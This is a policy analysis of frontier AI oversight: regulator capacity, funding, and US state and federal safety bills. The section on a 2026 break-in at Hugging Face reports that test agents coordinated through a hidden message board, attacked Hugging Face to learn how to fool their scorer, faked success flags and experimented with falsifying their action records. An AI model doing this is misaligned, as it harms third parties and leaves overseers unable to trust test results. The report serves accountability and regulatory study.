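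A government stake in an AI developer could improve oversight if it came with a board seat, because directors can see internal test results and question executives before a release. But when the government took about 10 percent of the chip maker Intel in August 2025, it received no board seat or special right to information, and it agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. A stake in OpenAI on similar terms would give the Treasury a financial interest in the company's success without giving it any more information about the company's models.

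That interest could be large. If the government owned 10 percent of a developer worth $1 trillion, a safety rule that reduced the company's value by 2 percent would cost the Treasury $2 billion on paper. The government already has an interest in the company's profits because it taxes them at 21 percent, but a falling share price is more visible than a future loss of tax revenue. A public stake might also persuade lenders that the government would never let the company fail, which would strengthen the implicit guarantee.

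Research on public utilities gives some reason to expect regulators to be lenient toward companies the government partly owns. In a 2016 article, David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro compared publicly and privately owned American power plants and water systems. The public ones broke clean air and drinking water laws more often, and regulators were less likely to punish them. Most of the public ones belonged to local governments, which can't easily go out of business or pass fines on to shareholders, so the result may not apply to a profitable company in which the government holds a minority stake.

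General Motors is a closer but less conclusive comparison. The Treasury owned 61 percent of the company after its 2009 rescue and sold its last shares in December 2013. Two months later, GM began recalling cars with a faulty ignition switch that a compensation fund eventually linked to 124 deaths. The federal safety regulator had considered opening an investigation in 2010, while the government owned the company, but decided against it. However, it had made the same decision in 2007, before the government had a stake, and GM had withheld information both times.

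A passive government stake would probably make officials somewhat more lenient, while a stake with real voting rights could make them more lenient or stricter. Congress could avoid this conflict of interest by giving safety inspectors a legal right to see developers' models and test results, which doesn't require the government to own shares.

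## Limited regulatory capacity and dependence on the companies

An inspector with a legal right to see a frontier model still needs the skill and computing power to test it. A government without enough regulatory capacity may settle for lenient rules even if no company has lobbied and no official worries about share prices.

### What a regulator must be able to do

A regulator of frontier AI must be able to see a model before its release, test it for dangerous capabilities, judge whether the results are reliable, investigate incidents, and make the company correct faults. These abilities depend on one another. An agency that could order a recall but couldn't run tests would have to base its order on the company's test results.

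Three public bodies do some of this work: the UK's AI Security Institute, the European Commission's AI Office, and CAISI, which the Trump administration renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence in 2026.

| Ability | CAISI | AI Security Institute | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| See a model before release | Only if the company agrees | Only if the company agrees, as the major developers have | Companies must notify it of models above the computing threshold, but don't need its approval to release them |
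| Test the model | Yes, on a very small budget | Yes, and it has tested more than 30 | Can demand access, including to source code, and appoint outside experts |
| Judge the result | Has some experts, but has stopped publishing its findings | Has more than 100 technical staff | Has some specialists and buys outside help |
| Investigate an incident | Can't demand records | Can't demand records | Companies must report serious incidents and answer its questions |
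| Compel a correction | No power of its own | No power | The Commission can restrict or recall a model and fine the company |

The EU has the strongest legal powers over AI developers, and the UK has put the most money into testing. The United States, where the leading developers have their headquarters, leads in neither. According to the NIST web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, CAISI, which is part of NIST, works through voluntary agreements and is "industry's primary point of contact" in the government. The Commerce Department has strong powers over exports, which it used against Anthropic's models in June, but they were not designed for safety testing.

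Congress gives CAISI $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to an Associated Press report (ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). The Washington think tank IFP put the total for the 2026 financial year at about $15 million, including a loan from a federal technology fund, and estimated that even a minimal version of the centre would need $26 million. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican sponsoring a bill to give CAISI a basis in law, thinks it probably needs close to $100 million (FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*).

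The UK's AI Security Institute has £66 million a year and priority access to public computing resources worth more than £1.5 billion. The science department's annual report, DSIT (2026), calls it the leading government body of its kind in the world. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Ministers justified the spending partly on economic grounds, saying the country would realise AI's opportunities only if it could withstand AI-enabled threats.

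The EU AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but they included lawyers, economists and administrators. It has sought outside help with evaluations through contracts worth about €9 million.

Even the British institute has far fewer resources than the companies it tests. Anthropic's computing commitments, at roughly $800 billion, are about 400 times the value of the public computing resources the institute shares with other British researchers. The companies also pay much more. The institute has advertised technical jobs at up to about £145,000, and the ordinary US civil service pay scale tops out just below $200,000. The Wall Street Journal calculated in late 2025 that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee.

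### Why officials rely on company tests

A frontier developer knows more about its models and their risks than the regulator does, which is called information asymmetry. The developer knows what data it trained a model on, which dangerous behaviours appeared during training, and how it tried to remove them. Its staff may have used the model for months before an outside tester gets a few weeks with it.

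Money makes the asymmetry worse. Suppose a model can carry out a certain cyberattack in 2 percent of its attempts. A tester who can afford 10 attempts has only an 18 percent chance of seeing it succeed at least once, while a company that makes 200 attempts has a 98 percent chance:

1 − 0.98^10 ≈ 0.18

1 − 0.98^200 ≈ 0.98

A tester with less money will usually find no evidence of danger, and may report this honestly. The British institute described a similar problem in July 2026, warning that lower-budget tests may understate what a model can do and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" (MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026)). When a test finds no danger, officials should therefore ask how much computing the tester used, but they can't compare that with the company's own effort unless the company discloses it.

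Officials can ask the company for its test results instead of running their own tests. This is cheaper and often more informative, but the company chooses the tests and decides what to report. It may also stop testing once it has a reassuring answer. A company can do all of this without being dishonest, and officials without a laboratory would find it hard to detect.

### How low capacity leads to lenient rules

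Officials who can't check whether companies obey a rule have reason to drop it, since it would burden honest companies while others could ignore it. They may replace it with a requirement they can check, such as publishing a document. California's SB 53 fits this pattern. It requires large developers to regularly send the state's emergency services office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The office can read the summaries, but it has no laboratory to repeat the tests. A duty to keep the risk below a certain level would have protected the public more directly, but the state could not have enforced it.

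Legislators were also responding to the bill's opponents, so low regulatory capacity is not necessarily why they chose disclosure. It would be the best explanation if officials had wanted a stricter duty, dropped it because nobody could verify compliance, and restored it once someone could.

Aviation has a better-documented case. After the 737 MAX crashes, senators asked why the US regulator had delegated so much to Boeing. Daniel Elwell, the regulator's acting head, replied in 2019 that it would need about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. Manufacturers had also lobbied for more delegation, but the regulator would have had to delegate a great deal even without that lobbying.

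Low capacity can also make a law look stricter than it is. The AI Act lets the Commission recall a model, but a company would challenge a recall in court, and the Commission would need evidence that stands up against the company's experts. Officials who doubt they could win may prefer to negotiate.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an AI agent has to break into software through one specified flaw. The people who built the test estimated that roughly 30 to 40 percent of the tasks were impossible. Some agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and found they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents eventually used this message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that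 they could fool it.

These findings come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, did the work with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

The two companies involved were the first to respond. Hugging Face says it cut off the agents' access on 13 July. According to The Decoder, OpenAI disclosed later that month that its own internal agents had broken in. Both companies acted without waiting for a regulator's inspection, and no regulator had staff at OpenAI who might have seen the message board. OpenAI later said that agents had been using similar boards in training since May. The main board still had new entries on 19 July.

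OpenAI agreed on 29 July to let METR investigate. METR asked for no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models to analyse the data. Its researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises, spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions. The transcripts included the agents' "chains of thought", the reasoning text a model generates before it acts.

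METR depended on OpenAI for almost everything else:

- OpenAI set the dates, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded both the earlier message boards and the agents' later intrusion into more of OpenAI's own systems.
- The agreement limited METR to seven questions about the attack. The strength of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the quality of its planned fixes were all out of scope.
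- METR could not run the model behind about 95 percent of the attacking agents. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either.
- METR could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems itself.
- OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. It allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' chains of thought, so METR had to paraphrase others.

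There were good reasons for some of these limits. A public report that described all of OpenAI's systems could help the next attacker, and it is sensible to restrict access to a model that has just attacked another company. OpenAI also did more than the original agreement required. The visit was planned for two days, and METR initially had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When METR pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited the researchers back twice and gave them a much larger set. METR then traced a random sample of 100 messages to the agents that wrote them, and concluded that the larger set included the agents responsible for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board.

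METR's account of what the agents did is therefore fairly reliable. But a report based only on the first visit would have been much worse, and METR was not entitled to the later visits.

The researchers also had too much text to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to analyse the transcripts, even though it accounted for about 5 percent of the attacking agents. The model made errors that the researchers didn't notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. METR could not rule out that the model had lied. A government investigator would face the same choice between slow human reading and an AI model that probably came from one of the regulated companies.

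The case also shows that test results can be unreliable. The agents worked out how to generate the "flags" that were supposed to prove a successful break-in, and about 7 percent of the transcripts contained small experiments in faking the record of an agent's actions. A regulator that received only the scores could not have known whether the agents had earned them.

### What governments could demand from OpenAI

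Governments' AI safety rules gave them little power to demand information about the break-in. CAISI and the British institute could ask OpenAI for records but could not compel it to provide them. California's reporting duty did not apply because, as McCandlish pointed out, its computing threshold excluded the incident.

The EU had more formal power, but the AI Act did not let the Commission fine providers of general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, three weeks after the attack. The act also exempts research and testing on models not yet on the market, and this exemption probably covers the internal model that did most of the damage. The Commission would have had a better case for asking about GPT-5.6 Sol because it was already public.

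Under ordinary law, prosecutors can still investigate a computer break-in and obtain records through the courts, and California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in November, could force the company to disclose documents. But courts are slow and exist mainly to settle who was responsible, while an official deciding whether other developers' agents are doing the same thing needs an answer within days.

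The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates plane crashes, can subpoena evidence, decide what to investigate and publish its own conclusions, but it can't order anyone to follow its recommendations. It depends on technical help from manufacturers, which take part in investigations because they know the aircraft best, but the board runs the investigation and controls what goes into the report. METR had neither of these last two powers. An AI incident board modelled on the NTSB could have used OpenAI's researchers to explain the data and still decided for itself to look at the period after 13 July.

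The UK government's main reason for not giving its institute legal powers also doesn't apply well to the Hugging Face attack. Asked in Parliament about such powers, Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, said that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use. That makes sense for a medical chatbot, which a medicines regulator can assess along with other medical products. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were part of a developer's internal test, so there was no point of use to regulate.

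### Whether the industry keeps regulators weak

Low capacity can explain lenient rules without any lobbying. But companies or their allies might also keep a regulator underfunded and badly led because that leads to lenient rules. In that case, the low capacity would be a result of capture rather than a separate explanation for the lenient rules.

The case of the mortgage company Fannie Mae shows what good evidence would look like. The company's federal regulator investigated its accounts in 2004 and published a full report in 2006. The report found that Fannie Mae had directed its lobbyists to get a provision into a spending bill that would cut the regulator's funding until the agency had a new director. The regulator was not neutral, but it had the company's internal documents.

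Nothing comparable has emerged about CAISI, and the public evidence on its budget mostly suggests the opposite. ABC News reported that OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, who previously worked at an AI company, told Congress in January 2026 that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop (2026)). Developers have good reasons to want a competent federal tester, because its approval could reassure customers and its existence would strengthen the argument that states don't need their own rules.

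Supporting a larger budget for CAISI doesn't mean developers want a strong regulator, because a well-funded CAISI that can test only what companies choose to show it would constrain them very little. Their position on giving it the power to demand access is better evidence of their intentions.

CAISI's leadership problems are more suspicious, but the known facts suggest politics rather than an industry plan. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, as director, then replaced him within days. A department official said only that the department had decided to go in a different direction (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). The Washington Post reported that officials removed Burns after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic (MeriTalk). Anthropic was then in a dispute with the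 Pentagon. If the Post is right, the administration lost an unusually qualified director because of its hostility to one developer. Anthropic's competitors may have welcomed his removal, but that isn't evidence that they arranged it.

The next director, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months. The head of CAISI's parent institute has been running it since then.

CAISI has also stopped publishing its evaluations. Budd (2026), a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to the White House on 26 June about reports that someone had directed it to stop. In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and the national cyber director, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A White House official attributed the planned move to coordination problems with the Commerce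 Department. Critics told the Associated Press that officials might alter or suppress findings to please the industry, while others thought that closeness to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

Both outcomes are possible, but outsiders already depend more on the companies because, without published results, they can no longer check a developer's claims about its model against CAISI's tests. Ending publication could benefit companies whose models did badly, a White House that wants to avoid embarrassing reports, or intelligence officials who want to keep hacking methods secret, so the change alone doesn't show who wanted it.

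The British institute's budget, by contrast, has grown despite its leaders' ties to AI developers. Its chief scientist and research director have led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Its chief technology officer used to lead OpenAI's governance team and now also advises the prime minister. These ties may have helped the institute recruit people who can understand a company's tests, but they could also make its staff more sympathetic to the companies.

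### Higher pay, fees and compulsory access

Governments can't match the salaries of frontier developers, but the British institute's success in recruiting suggests that they don't have to. Interesting work, early access to models and a public purpose make up part of the difference. Paying each of 50 technical experts an extra $150,000 a year would cost the US government $7.5 million, which is three-quarters of CAISI's present appropriation but a tiny share of the federal budget. Higher pay will help less if the White House treats experience at a company it disfavors as a reason to remove someone.

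Fees on developers could pay for much more. A $100 million budget split equally among five companies would be $20 million each, which Anthropic takes in within three hours. The US Food and Drug Administration has collected fees from drug companies since 1992, which let it hire more reviewers and approve drugs faster. In return, it accepted review deadlines, and it renegotiates the terms with the industry every five years. In 2008, Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues found that drugs approved just before the deadlines were more likely to have safety problems later, though the FDA disputed their data.

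A fee doesn't make a regulator independent if politicians can still withhold the money. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac paid for their own regulator through fees, but Congress had to approve its spending every year, which gave lobbyists a chance to influence its budget. Congress removed that requirement for the successor agency in 2008. A fee for AI testing would work best if the law set the amount by formula and the agency could spend it without annual approval.

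Even with more money and staff, a government could not have gained access to OpenAI in July without the company's consent. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, therefore wants a dedicated UK regulator that can compel access to models, set conditions for their release and intervene after harm (MLex, *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group*, 2026). Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, defended voluntary testing in August but did not rule out legislation (eWeek, *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*, 2026).

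The best argument against forcing companies to give access is that they might become less open. The British institute says that close collaboration gives it privileged access to how developers build their models, and a company that expects penalties may hand over only what the law requires. But voluntary access is least dependable when a company has something to hide. Parliament could reduce this conflict by keeping the institute as a laboratory that works with companies and giving a separate regulator the power to demand access, which it would use only if cooperation failed.

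### Private evaluators under public supervision

Governments could also rely on private evaluators such as METR, which already have scarce expertise and can hire faster than a civil service. But if each company chooses its own evaluator, as under the White House accord, it can avoid strict ones, and evaluators will know that being strict could lose them work.

METR takes no payment for such assessments, but it needs good relationships with companies to do its work, and it was unusually frank about this dependence. Its researchers knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident. They acknowledged that this affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and agreeing redactions, but they stood by their conclusions. Although there is no reason to doubt their sincerity, readers can't tell what researchers with guaranteed access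 would have written.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that evaluators can be much more accurate when the companies they evaluate don't choose or pay them. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state regulator to test another system on a random half of 473 factories. The regulator assigned these factories an auditor at random, paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool, and sent someone else to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories polluted less.

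A similar system for frontier AI would have a public body assign the evaluators, pay them from fees on all developers and guarantee their access. This would be harder to run than Gujarat's system, because very few organisations can evaluate a frontier model, and choosing randomly among three or four would still let companies get to know them all. Repeating an evaluation is also much harder than taking a second sample from a chimney. METR's investigation used about $400,000 worth of computing, so repeating 25 like it at full price would use up CAISI's whole annual appropriation, leaving nothing for staff.

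## Whether safety legislation gave way in the United States

In August 2024 California's legislature passed a safety bill for frontier developers that was stricter than any now law in the United States. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. California, New York and Illinois have since enacted milder laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Congress has passed nothing comparable, but some bills its members drafted in 2026 go further than any of the three state laws.

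### SB 1047 and the veto

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the vetoed bill, SB 1047, in February 2024. Its final text covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety plan, protect the model from theft and make sure it could shut the model down completely. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked each developer every year. The attorney general could have asked a court to stop a violation. If the violation had caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could also have sought a fine of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model.

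Wiener had already weakened the bill to win support. In July 2024 Anthropic told legislators that it would support SB 1047 only if they amended it. It asked them to drop a planned state agency for frontier models and to stop the state from penalising companies before any harm had occurred. It argued that the science of AI safety was still too young for detailed rules. In August Wiener moved the bill a long way towards Anthropic's position. He dropped the agency, removed the threat of perjury charges, restricted penalties before harm and replaced a duty to provide "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty to take "reasonable care". Dario Amodei then wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he wasn't certain.

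OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that Congress should regulate frontier models and that a state law could drive engineers out of California. Elon Musk supported the bill even though it would have applied to his own company, xAI.

Some prominent opponents of the bill didn't work for the companies. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, warned that it would harm academic research and open-source models. Eight Democratic members of Congress from California asked Newsom to veto it. Two years later, one of them, Scott Peters, cosponsored a federal bill that would require outside audits and let the government suspend a model. Peters may have preferred federal regulation all along, or he may have thought the risks were greater by 2026. Either explanation fits his record better than simple deference to the companies.

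Newsom gave two main reasons for the veto. He wrote that the bill judged models by their size and cost, so it would miss smaller dangerous models and give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model. The first reason doesn't fit his signing of SB 53 in 2025, because that law uses the same computing threshold and puts its main duties on even fewer companies. The second reason fits better, since SB 53 sets no standard for how safe a model has to be.

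Concern for the industry probably contributed too. Two weeks before the veto, Newsom said at a technology conference that the bill could have a chilling effect, particularly on open-source developers, and in his veto message he noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. His statements are better evidence of his motives than the companies' letters, but they don't show that he would have signed the bill if the industry had been based in another state.

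### What disappeared between SB 1047 and SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. In June 2025 they recommended more transparency, protection for whistleblowers, incident reporting and outside verification of companies' claims. Wiener rewrote SB 53 to follow much of this advice, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. Four of SB 1047's duties had gone:

- to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm, and not to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of it;
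- to be able to shut a model down completely;
- to hire an outside auditor every year;
- for cloud companies, to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

The deadline for reporting most incidents went from 72 hours in SB 1047 to 15 days in SB 53. Penalties also fell. For a model that used $200 million worth of computing, SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of $20 million for a first violation that caused harm and $60 million for later ones. Under SB 53, the state can seek at most $1 million per violation.

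SB 53 also added some duties. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the largest must tell the state about risks from models they use only internally. Both bills protected whistleblowers.

The companies' positions changed as the legislation did. Anthropic, which had been lukewarm about SB 1047, endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it. Meta and OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 but welcomed SB 53 once it was signed. In August 2025 OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the European code of practice or a testing agreement with the US government. The final law met only a small part of that request, by letting California accept an equally strict federal standard for incident reports. Several technology trade groups opposed SB 53 to the end.

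There is a good argument that SB 53 is better designed than SB 1047. "Reasonable care" has a fairly clear meaning for a driver or a surgeon because courts have judged many similar cases, but in 2024 there was no settled practice for preventing a model from helping someone make a weapon. California also had no laboratory to check whether developers had met such a duty. Under SB 53, the attorney general can penalise a developer for breaking its own published framework, which is easier to prove. Legislators can also learn from the frameworks before they write anything stricter.

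That argument explains why the duty of care disappeared, but not why the audits did. A state without a laboratory needs outside auditors more than one that can run its own tests, and Newsom's advisers had recommended outside verification. Legislators removed the audits and other provisions to meet opponents' objections. The lower fines are also hard to defend as better design, because a disclosure rule works just as well with a larger penalty. California's change in the kind of rule it used was therefore defensible, but the state then gave way on verification and enforcement.

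SB 1047 had the same computing threshold as SB 53, fixed at 10^26 operations until 2027, so it would probably not have covered the Hugging Face break-in either.

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and the first public accusation of a violation came within weeks. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for a model with such strong hacking abilities. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously for long periods, and that the framework's wording had been ambiguous. Because SB 53 holds companies to their own frameworks, it gives them a reason to write vague ones. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California implements the law will influence AI governance across the United States and abroad.

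### The RAISE Act before and after its amendments

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, when SB 53 was still a bill. The version it passed resembled SB 1047. It covered companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. It prohibited them from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required them to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Before the vote, the sponsors dropped the outside audits that earlier drafts had required.

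Technology companies and investors lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul to veto or rewrite the bill. Anthropic's Jack Clark publicly complained that it was too broad and that multimillion-dollar fines for minor technical violations could hurt smaller companies. Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor, replied that it applied only to companies that spent far more than a start-up could.

Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to amend it. The amended law uses much of SB 53's wording and applies its main duties to companies with revenue above $500 million. The amendments removed the ban on releasing dangerous models, lowered the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, and delayed the start date by about nine months, to January 2027. Legislators kept the 72-hour deadline and, unlike California's, created an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers.

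The text therefore moved towards the companies' position on almost every point they had complained about. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the result, though both said they would prefer a federal law. Hochul said she wanted a common standard for the country's leading technology states, which is a respectable reason and accounts for most of the changes, including the lower fines. But California's legislators had arrived at that standard partly by giving way to opponents, so when New York copied it, companies gained the same concessions without having to win the argument again.

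### The moratorium and the order against state laws

In March 2025 OpenAI and Google told the White House that they wanted federal law to override state rules on frontier models. Two months later the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Supporters put the moratorium in that bill because the bill needed only a simple majority in the Senate, whereas most bills need 60 votes. To satisfy the Senate's rules on budget bills, Senator Ted Cruz tied the moratorium to federal broadband grants.

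Amodei opposed the moratorium in the New York Times, arguing that AI was changing too fast for a ten-year ban. Republican governors and attorneys general from both parties also objected. Cruz and Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee negotiated a five-year version with exceptions for child safety and for laws that protect musicians from imitation, but Blackburn soon abandoned it. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

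This was a clear defeat for the companies that wanted preemption. But fewer senators opposed preemption than voted against it, because Cruz himself voted with the majority after his deal collapsed. The debate was also mostly about children, musicians and states' rights, so the result is weak evidence of how senators would vote on a safety rule for frontier models.

Republican leaders tried to add preemption to the annual defence bill that autumn and failed again. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order instead. It told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It told the Commerce Department to list state laws that the department considered burdensome and to withhold some broadband money from states that had them. It also asked White House officials to draft a bill for Congress that would override state rules, with exceptions for subjects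 such as child safety.

Trump's order can discourage states but can't repeal their laws. Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week after the order, and Illinois passed its own frontier safety bill in the spring. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that states have continued to enact AI laws despite the administration's campaign. The threat of lawsuits may still have made some legislators more cautious, and Hochul was negotiating the final details of the RAISE Act when Trump signed the order.

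### From the June draft to the FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption, and Lori Trahan of Massachusetts eventually agreed. She wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had persuaded her to support a bill, according to LawAI, a research institute that studies AI law.

The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft published on 4 June 2026, would have required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents on the same timetable as in California, with fines of up to $1 million a day. The draft also restored outside checks. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, CAISI would have licensed "independent verification organizations" to examine whether a developer followed its framework and whether the framework was good enough. The draft would have authorised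 $100 million a year for CAISI, ten times its current appropriation, and let it pay technical experts above the normal government scale. In return, for three years, states would have lost the power to regulate the development of AI models.

Groups representing industry, civil society and labour all opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that preempting the states would be a "generational mistake". The group ran advertisements against preemption in Trahan's home state. Carson also helps lead Public First, which Anthropic has funded, but his advocacy group has criticised bills in terms that no large developer has used. LawAI praised the draft's safety rules but concluded that its preemption made it harmful on balance.

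Seven weeks later, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the frontier safety part of the draft as a bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). Trahan's office said the sponsors had narrowed the preemption and improved the audits in response to outside comments, according to Capitol Releases' *What They're Saying*. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had criticised the draft, supported the bill.

The preemption became narrower in subject, as critics had wanted. The June draft would have overridden any state law aimed at the development of AI models, including a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. The July bill covers only catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, so the training-data law would probably survive. But the July bill also drops the three-year limit, which would make the override permanent. Americans for Responsible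 Innovation objected that the bill would permanently restrict what states can do.

The rest of the bill became stricter in some ways and weaker in others. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), it sorts developers into three levels:

- All companies that train a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents.
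- Those with at least $1 billion in AI spending and more than $50 million in revenue over three years must also publish a safety framework and pay for an annual audit.
- Those with at least $10 billion in AI spending and more than $5 billion in revenue must also hire a licensed verification organisation, which can see their unredacted records at any time.

This would catch a heavily funded laboratory with few customers, which California's test of annual revenue misses.

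The bill would also let the Commerce secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use for 45 days after a preliminary finding that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only with a fresh finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day, or $450 million over a full 45-day suspension.

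The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act removed the draft's whistleblower protections and its $100 million a year in funding. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill gives its new under secretary for AI security no budget, no special hiring powers and little authority to charge fees, yet expects three sets of regulations within 180 days. The sponsors may have made these cuts because the bill contains only the parts of the draft that fall under Commerce, and they could put the rest in other bills. If they don't, the law would grant strong powers without providing the staff to use them.

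The bill's computing threshold matters more than the missing money. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lets the under secretary raise the threshold by regulation but not lower it. The threshold would start at 10^26 operations, which would leave out most of Anthropic's 2026 models, and only Congress could bring them in. Anthropic has publicly asked for the opposite. A rule whose coverage regulators can only narrow would suit developers as training becomes more efficient, but the sponsors most likely assumed computing use would keep growing and didn't want to burden small companies later.

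The second detail is the bill's standard of safety, under which verification organisations would judge whether the largest developers had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. A 1 percent chance of a $100 billion disaster has an expected cost of $1 billion, so a model with that risk would pass if its expected benefits were worth more. Popular models could easily pass, and most of the people exposed to the disaster would not share in the developer's profits. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that developers would make the first judgement themselves and have a strong incentive to release their models, but credited the bill with letting the government step in afterwards.

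The Hugging Face break-in became public in the same month. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and cosponsor, then asked for a committee vote in September and for rules on containment, meaning measures to keep a model inside its test environment (Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*).

### Anthropic's own bill

In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He thought the bill could make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it already was, and could block stronger rules later.

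Some of the criticism applies to both bills. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* noted that Anthropic's draft applies only when 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage are at stake, and that it would make the Commerce Department the only agency able to stop a model. The FRONTIER Act uses almost the same figures, which come from SB 53. It also makes an emergency order from the Commerce secretary the only way the federal government can restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That clause would protect companies from the kind of improvised restriction that the government imposed on Anthropic's models in June, but it would also prevent officials from using other powers in an emergency.

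The draft is still evidence against the view that Anthropic wants the strictest rules it can get. The company privately promoted its own text instead of endorsing a bipartisan bill with audits and emergency powers, though it may have thought its version was more likely to pass.

### The Senate draft, the SAFE AI Act and a proposed ban

In September three senators, Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, were negotiating a bill that would bring back the two most important ideas in SB 1047. Stan, relaying a Reuters report based on unnamed sources, described a duty of care requiring companies to design their models with the goal of preventing catastrophes. The government could also block the release of some models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge those decisions in federal court. The senators had not agreed on how much power the government should have or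 who should run the tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers be required to test their models with government experts. The bill would also override state AI laws.

On 16 September a coalition including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen asked Senate leaders for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits, and a federal minimum that states could exceed. In its letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), the coalition argued that Congress should not "eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards".

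Two months later, Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, adopted that last demand in an outline of the SAFE AI Act, published on 19 November. The act would require safety frameworks and incident reports, and would provide for civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. Jacobs called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy said it would leave room for Utah to set its own safeguards (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)).

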